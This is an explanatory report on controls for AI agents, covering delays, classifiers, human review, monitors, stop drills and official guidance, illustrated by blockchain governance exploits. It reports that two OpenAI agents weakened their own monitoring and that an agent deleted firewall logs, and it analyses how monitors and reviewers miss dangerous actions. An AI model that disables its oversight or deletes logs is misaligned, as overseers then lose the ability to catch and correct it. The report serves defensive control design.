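Blockchain projects provide some of the clearest examples of delays that failed, because their rules and transactions are public. Many let holders of a digital token vote on software changes, and some use a timelock, which delays when an approved change takes effect.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, allowed emergency changes after 24 hours if holders of two-thirds of the voting power agreed (*Balancing Security and Liquidity*, 2025). In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden instructions (*The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, 2023). Nobody stopped the proposal during the required 24 hours. On April 17, the attacker borrowed enough money to hold the necessary majority for a single transaction, which approved the proposal and took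 about $182 million. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's profit at $76 million.

The delay worked as designed, but it did not require anyone to read the proposal. It also ended before the most alarming sign appeared, which was that one unknown party suddenly held most of the votes. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that this majority existed for only one transaction. Another 24 hours between the vote and the payment would have given people a chance to see what had happened and stop the payment, provided that someone had the power to cancel it.

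A delay on an agent's action can have the same flaw if the agent picks its exact targets after the wait has started. As with an approval, the action should be fixed and visible before the wait begins, and any change to it should restart the wait.

A delay helps only if the people who notice a harmful action can cancel it. In July 2024, members of Compound, a lending service on a blockchain, publicly flagged a proposal to move 499,000 of its COMP tokens into an outside program, but it passed anyway. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that votes in favour rose sharply near the end, and the last one arrived eight minutes before voting closed. Compound's members then voted to put a jointly controlled account in charge of the timelock, which delays approved proposals. A company can avoid this problem by naming at least two people who can each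 cancel a delayed action alone.

### Compound: a delay that held back the repair

Three years earlier, Compound had the opposite problem. Every change to its software had to go through review, a vote and a timelock. On September 29, 2021, a change took effect with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than the service owed them. The process had failed to catch the bug, and nobody had voted against the change.

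The process then slowed down the repair. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that there were no administrator controls to stop the payments and that any change would take seven days, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Blockworks notes that the wait was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through. CoinMarketCap reported that by October 3, users had claimed about 354,000 COMP, worth more than $110 million, and had returned 117,000 of it.

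Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) gives the rest of the timeline. A member submitted the first fix within hours of the discovery, and a large majority voted for it. The member cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. A second fix took effect on October 8, nine days after the bug. In mid-October, about 200,000 COMP were still missing.

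Compound's delay was still useful, because it left time to discover that the first fix was faulty, even after most voters had approved it. But Compound lacked a quick way to stop the payments while its members worked out a proper repair. A pause can also do harm by holding up rewards, but users can usually collect them later, whereas Compound had to ask people to send back money they had already taken.

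A company that runs AI agents should therefore make stopping them faster than starting them. Someone on call should be able to suspend an agent, freeze its payments or revoke its token immediately, while resuming payments or changing the rules can go through the normal delay. If a delayed action becomes an emergency, such as deleting a volume that is filling up a server, a person with a separate credential can end the delay early and record the reason. The agent should never be able to do this itself, because an agent that is trying hard to finish a task may treat every task as urgent.

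### Clearance periods between agents

When one company's agent buys something from another's, a delay in one company's software may not be enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, observe that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A buyer can hold its own payment before sending it, but to get the money back afterwards, it needs the seller or whoever handles the money to cooperate. The two companies can agree in advance on a clearance period during which the payment is provisional and either can dispute it.

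*RAILS* (2026) specifies such a period for trade between agents. A payment becomes final only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The evidence that the seller delivered is of a strong enough kind for this contract.
- The system that checked the evidence is confident enough in its verdict.
- No serious disagreement between the checkers is unresolved.
- The time for appeals has run out.

While a payment is provisional, whoever handles the money must be able to reverse it. The payment stays provisional for as long as it is disputed, so this design, unlike Beanstalk's emergency rule, doesn't let weak evidence become acceptable just because time has passed. The specification is a proposal, and there is no evidence yet of how often agents would raise disputes or how long the disputes would take.

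A clearance period makes the seller wait for money that the buyer may reclaim. It can also confuse agents. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests how agents handle payments whose outcome is not yet certain. In one task, a customer's payment goes out at time 10 and settles at time 300, but the message confirming it gets lost. The agent takes over at time 120 and has until time 600 to ship the goods. If it concludes that the payment has failed and sends a new one, it charges the customer twice. The agent should wait, query the authoritative record again and ship once the payment has settled, which takes about a third of the time available. Four of the nine strategies tested failed to do this.

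Software that delays an agent's actions should therefore report "pending" as a separate status and show when the action will become final. It should also refuse duplicate requests, as Khan's gate does.

### Queues, gaps and secrets

Delayed actions pile up, and the size of the pile is easy to calculate:

*actions waiting = new requests per day × delay in days*

If a company's agents request 300 deletions a day and each waits 48 hours, about 600 are waiting at any moment. At one minute each, checking the new ones would take five hours a day. A longer delay would lengthen the queue without reducing this work. A reviewer who scrolls through hundreds of harmless deletions is also likely to miss the bad one, as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands. The company can group related deletions into one notice and highlight unusual ones, such as any that affect production or recently changed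 data. Temporary files that the agent created itself don't need a delay.

If nobody receives the notices, the delay only postpones the loss. Each delayed action needs a named person who knows how to cancel it and who gets the notice through a channel the agent can't suppress. Practising with a harmless deletion helps, because a team that has never used the undo function may spend much of the delay looking for it.

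Delaying one action doesn't slow down other actions that can cause the same harm. An agent that has to wait before deleting a file may still be able to overwrite it immediately, and one that has to wait before paying a new supplier may be able to change the bank details of an existing one. The inventory of actions should list such alternatives next to the delayed action, so that the company can apply the same delay to each or remove the agent's permission to use it.

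Nobody can undo a disclosure, so a delay protects secret information only if it comes before anyone else can see the information. Holding an outgoing email for an hour gives people time to notice that the wrong customer list is attached, but soft delete does not protect the list once the email has arrived.

Soft delete can cause problems after a leak because it keeps the data that the company wants to destroy. If an agent has copied customer records to a shared folder, the company should immediately cut off access to the folder and check whether anyone who had access can still restore the deleted files during the waiting period.

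## Combine the controls and test them

Every control described so far lets some dangerous actions through, so a company needs to estimate how many would get past all of them. Multiplying the controls' miss rates can give too low an estimate, because two controls often miss the same actions. If an automatic check misses 10% of dangerous actions and a reviewer misses 50%, the two together miss 5% only if the reviewer still catches half of the actions the check missed.

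### What a second control adds

The correct formula counts only what the first control let through:

*combined miss rate = first control's miss rate × second control's miss rate on the actions the first one missed*

Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers is unusually useful here because it records both the classifier's decision and a person's decision on the same commands. Anthropic published five of the counts, and the others can be calculated by subtraction.

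| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their misses (11.0% and 86.4%) were independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, but 110 did. The most that could have gotten past both was 116, the number the classifier missed.

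People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Presumably, people also saw no harm in some of the commands that the classifier allowed.

Multiplying was only slightly wrong here because the testers caught so little anyway. With better controls, the error can be much larger. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at spotting fake images in legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. Between people and any one model, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.34. If two controls have the same miss rate *m* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

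*combined miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

For two controls that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Second control | Correlation with the first | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| A person checking a model | 0.26 to 0.34 | 3.3% to 4.1% |
| Another model | 0.66 to 0.84 | 6.9% to 8.6% |

The correlations may differ between commands and images, but a second model could plausibly add much less protection than we would expect from its miss rate alone.

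The same problem affects delays. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of wrong deletions, and a 48-hour delay lets people cancel 98% of the mistakes they would eventually notice. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that 0.3% of wrong deletions get through. But the deletions the classifier misses may also look normal to colleagues. If nobody would ever notice 30% of them, the combined miss rate is about 5%, roughly 16 times the first estimate.

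### What the testers' result means for review

Adding habitual human review to the classifier stopped only six more commands out of 1,053, and somebody had to answer every prompt in every session. A company with a comparable classifier can drop the prompts for routine commands with very little loss of protection.

The testers had none of their own data at stake, so the result doesn't show that careful review is useless. If a careful reviewer caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would rise to 94.5%. Whether anyone could do that is unknown, and it would be hard because the classifier has already removed the most obvious dangers.

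Controls that don't judge the action complement a classifier better than controls that do. For example, a credential without permission to delete blocks a deletion even if it looks harmless. It also helps if a classifier and a reviewer use different evidence, because if both rely on the same misleading tool description, they will probably make the same mistake. AWS similarly recommends giving fixed rules the final say when sorting requests by risk, because a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could wrongly rate a request as low-risk.

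### A coding agent with access to production systems

Suppose a coding agent makes about 400 tool calls each working day and can deploy code and change the live database. The frequencies, limits and delays in this example are assumed, and a company would replace them with its own.

| Action | Control | Delay | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit project files (330 a day) | Sandbox that contains no secrets | None | Alarm for mass deletion or overwriting |
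| Run tests and scripts (30 a day) | Sandbox with a temporary database | None | Alarm for any attempt to reach production |
| Run other commands (38 a day) | Fixed rules, then a classifier | None | Weekly review of blocked commands |
| Install a new package version (3 a week) | Fixed rule on the version's age | 7 days from publication, except for security fixes | Security advisories |
| Deploy code (2 a day) | Confirmation prompt | 30 minutes with 5% of users before full release | Rising errors reverse the release |
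| Change live records (weekly) | Saved old values, a limit of 100 records and a confirmation prompt | None | Alarm if the number changed differs from the number approved |
| Delete a storage volume (monthly) | Soft delete, with notice to two people | 3 working days | Alarm if any program still needs the volume |
| Create a token or change permissions (never needed) | Credential without this permission | Not applicable | Alarm for any attempt |

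Deployments and database changes produce 2.2 prompts a day. Hossain and colleagues measured a median reading time of 33 seconds for consequence-based prompts. At that rate, reading the day's prompts takes just over a minute. If each request waits ten minutes for an answer, the waits total 22 minutes a day, and the agent can often do other work meanwhile.

If we also assume that each check takes three seconds, the classifier adds about two minutes a day. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block a command about once every seven working days. Blocks may be more common in practice. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some were presumably correct.

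A stricter rule would take far more time. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, requiring approval for everything the agent can't restore exactly produced about one prompt for every five calls. At that rate, this agent would generate 87 prompts a day. Reading them would take 48 minutes, and waiting ten minutes for each would take more than 14 hours in total.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That probably includes waiting for the next instruction as well as for approvals.

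### An agent that pays invoices

An agent that pays invoices takes fewer kinds of action, and almost all of the risk is in where it sends the money. This arrangement assumes 40 invoices a day.

| Action | Control | Delay | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders (40 a day) | Read-only credential | None | Log |
| Pay a known supplier up to €1,000 when the order, amount and bank account all match (30 a day) | Inline check, with a limit of €15,000 a day in total | 1 working day | Duplicates and running totals for each supplier |
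| Pay a larger invoice, or one that doesn't match its order (9 a day) | Confirmation prompt | 1 working day | The same |
| Pay a new supplier or a changed bank account (1 a day) | Confirmation after a phone call to the supplier | 3 working days | Notice to the supplier's previous contact |
| Change a limit or the list of approved suppliers (never needed) | Credential without this permission | Not applicable | Alarm for any attempt |

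The finance team answers ten prompts a day. Nine take about five minutes in total, and the tenth takes perhaps ten minutes because of the call. About 42 payments are waiting at any moment. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, a wait of one to three days won't make payments late as long as the agent starts early enough. A person can make the occasional urgent payment directly.

The phone call helps because it adds new evidence. A second reviewer who looks at the same forged invoice may well repeat the first one's mistake. The caller has to use a number that the company already had or found independently, since the number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger.

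The daily limit caps losses from automatic payments at €15,000 for each day whose payments have left the bank account. The cap holds even if every judgement is wrong and every bad invoice passes the inline check.

The narrow credentials guard against a different failure, an attacker misusing the agent's access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. In the arrangement above, the same attacker could request payments but couldn't raise the limit or approve a new supplier.

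### What the monitor does in these arrangements

A monitor is most valuable when it triggers the cancellation of a delayed action before the action runs. Before relying on it for this, a company has to find out what its monitor can stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions while the agents continue to run. The service can halt some conversations, but for others it only sends an alert, and it doesn't cover requests through one of OpenAI's older interfaces. OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the company has to check its own systems to see whether the agent has stopped.

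Monitoring also limits repeated harm. The coding agent's alarm for mass deletion can suspend the agent after it deletes 100 files instead of 50,000. The suspension should be automatic, because people can follow up only a few alarms. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people review about 50 of them, selected by automatic filtering.

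Misuse spread over time can get past checks on single actions, according to IT Brief New Zealand's coverage of OpenAI. For the invoice agent, the monitor can keep running totals and detect that a supplier who normally sends two invoices a month has sent 15. It can then slow the agent down instead of stopping it. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, slowing the agent reduced breaches of a soft limit by 89.5% compared with rules without this response.

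The remaining use is to improve the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends prioritizing cases where a control triggered or a reviewer refused an action. If the classifier keeps blocking the same harmless command, a narrow exception would save time. If reviewers refuse several payments for the same reason, the inline check can probably refuse similar payments by itself.

### Why the agent must not control its own controls

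If an agent can switch off its controls, they can all fail at once. Suppose three independent controls each miss 10% of dangerous actions, so that only 0.1% get past all three. If there is also a 1% chance that the agent disables all of them before a dangerous action, the total rises to about 1.1%:

*combined miss rate = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011*

A fourth control that the agent can also disable would barely change this figure.

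An agent can weaken its own monitoring without a bad motive. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found in October that two agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

In a simpler example from the Australian guidance, someone asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them because its permissions allow this. The guidance therefore says that agents must not change their own privileges or have write access to logs, and that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval.

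The rules, alarms, delay settings, backups and approval keys should all be under accounts that the agent can't use. Coding agents need particular care because their controls may themselves be code. If the settings for those controls are in the project the agent edits, it could change them during ordinary work. The settings should be in a separate repository where a person has to approve each change.

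### Five tests

A company can test both arrangements without putting anything real at risk. The thresholds in this table are suggestions and not an established standard.

| Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request harmless stand-ins for each dangerous action, including one on a Friday evening | A control blocks each one, or someone cancels it in time | The test target changes before anyone has decided |
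| Have the person on call stop a harmless repeating task | The slowest of ten drills takes under five minutes | The screen shows "stopped" but requests keep arriving |
| Try the stand-ins through every credential and interface the agent could find | Each route applies the same control | A change appears without a matching approval |
| Restore the live data from a backup | Service returns within four hours, with at most one hour of records missing | Recovery depends on the provider, or colleagues' later work disappears |
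| Plant fake dangerous requests among the real prompts | Reviewers refuse at least 16 of 20 | Refusals fall as the number of prompts rises |

A stand-in for a harmful action has to go through the same controls as the real one. An empty storage volume can stand in for the customer database, and a €1 payment to the company's own second account can stand in for paying a fraudulent invoice. To show with 95% confidence that an automatic check misses less than 5% of such actions, the company needs the check to catch all of 59 varied stand-ins, or all but one of 93. The company can tell whether the controls fail on the same cases only if it runs each stand-in past every control separately, even when the first one blocks it.

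Stop drills should measure the time until the agent's last request reaches the system it acts on, because a button or status message may show success too early. The person on call should use the device they normally carry, since Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. Some drills should take place at night.

**Routes.** For this test, the company first searches the agent's machine for credentials and lists every way to reach each service, including the dashboard, the command line, direct connections and old versions of the programming interface. Deleting a test volume through each route would have revealed the missing delay at PocketOS. The company should repeat the test whenever a provider changes its interface or someone adds a tool or token.

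**Restoration.** The team restores the data to a separate environment and checks that the agent's credentials can't delete the copy used for the restoration. The test data should include work a colleague did after the agent's action, and the team should check that it survives. Comparing the result with the original state can miss this loss. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the database matched its original state exactly even though the undo had erased someone's later work.

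A team can test its reviewers by planting fake requests among the real ones. Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Software adds images of fictional weapons to between 1% and 4% of bags and immediately tells screeners whether they were right to raise an alarm. At a 4% rate, the coding agent's reviewers, who see 2.2 prompts a day, would get one fake request about every 11 working days, and collecting 20 would take most of a year. A small team could plant fakes more often, but that may make reviewers more alert than usual.

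Twenty requests give only a rough measurement. If reviewers refuse 16, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 56% to 94%. The fake requests should include dangerous actions that the automatic check has missed, since those are the ones that would reach a reviewer. They also need to look realistic, or reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the danger.

If the catch rate falls, the first remedy is to send reviewers fewer, clearer prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The paper argues that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervision requires, so reviewers should keep doing some of the work themselves. A finance reviewer could, for example, match a few invoices by hand each week.

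### How official guidance compares

Official guidance supports most of this design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They recommend requiring approval before high-impact actions and basing safeguards on impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend that agents stop and ask a person in uncertain situations.

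The guidance is much less clear about which actions count as "high impact", and gives no definition or threshold. Its examples of actions where mistakes have serious consequences are system resets, deleting critical records and "network egress" (sending data out of the network). Read literally, the last example would require a person to approve every web request.

Other documents are equally vague. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency refers to "irreversible or high-risk actions". OpenAI's guide recommends human approval for "consequential actions". Two careful people could read any of these phrases and disagree about whether the invoice agent needs approval for a €900 payment.

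AWS's guidance is more specific but harder to follow. Its baseline lets agents read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If half of the coding agent's 330 daily file operations were edits, this would produce 165 prompts a day for low-risk changes alone. Yet AWS warns that sending everything to people produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Its narrow standing approvals could remove many of these prompts, but a sandbox would do so with less effort. AWS also recommends watching for signs of reviewer fatigue, but gives no threshold for concern.

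The Australian guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This might be little safer than approval by one agent if they all use the same or similar models, because they may all make the same mistake, as the models did with the fake images.

The same guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Neither arrangement would meet that condition, since one agent can change a live database and the other can move money. But the guidance also explains how to supervise high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if they were never allowed. An organisation that has to follow the guidance should get a ruling on whether it permits such agents before giving one access to production.

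None of these documents gives the length of a delay, a time limit for stopping an agent or a minimum catch rate for reviewers. A company therefore has to write its own figures next to each action in its inventory. An auditor can test a rule such as "a person approves any payment over €1,000 or to a changed bank account", but can't test a promise to keep a human in the loop for high-impact actions.
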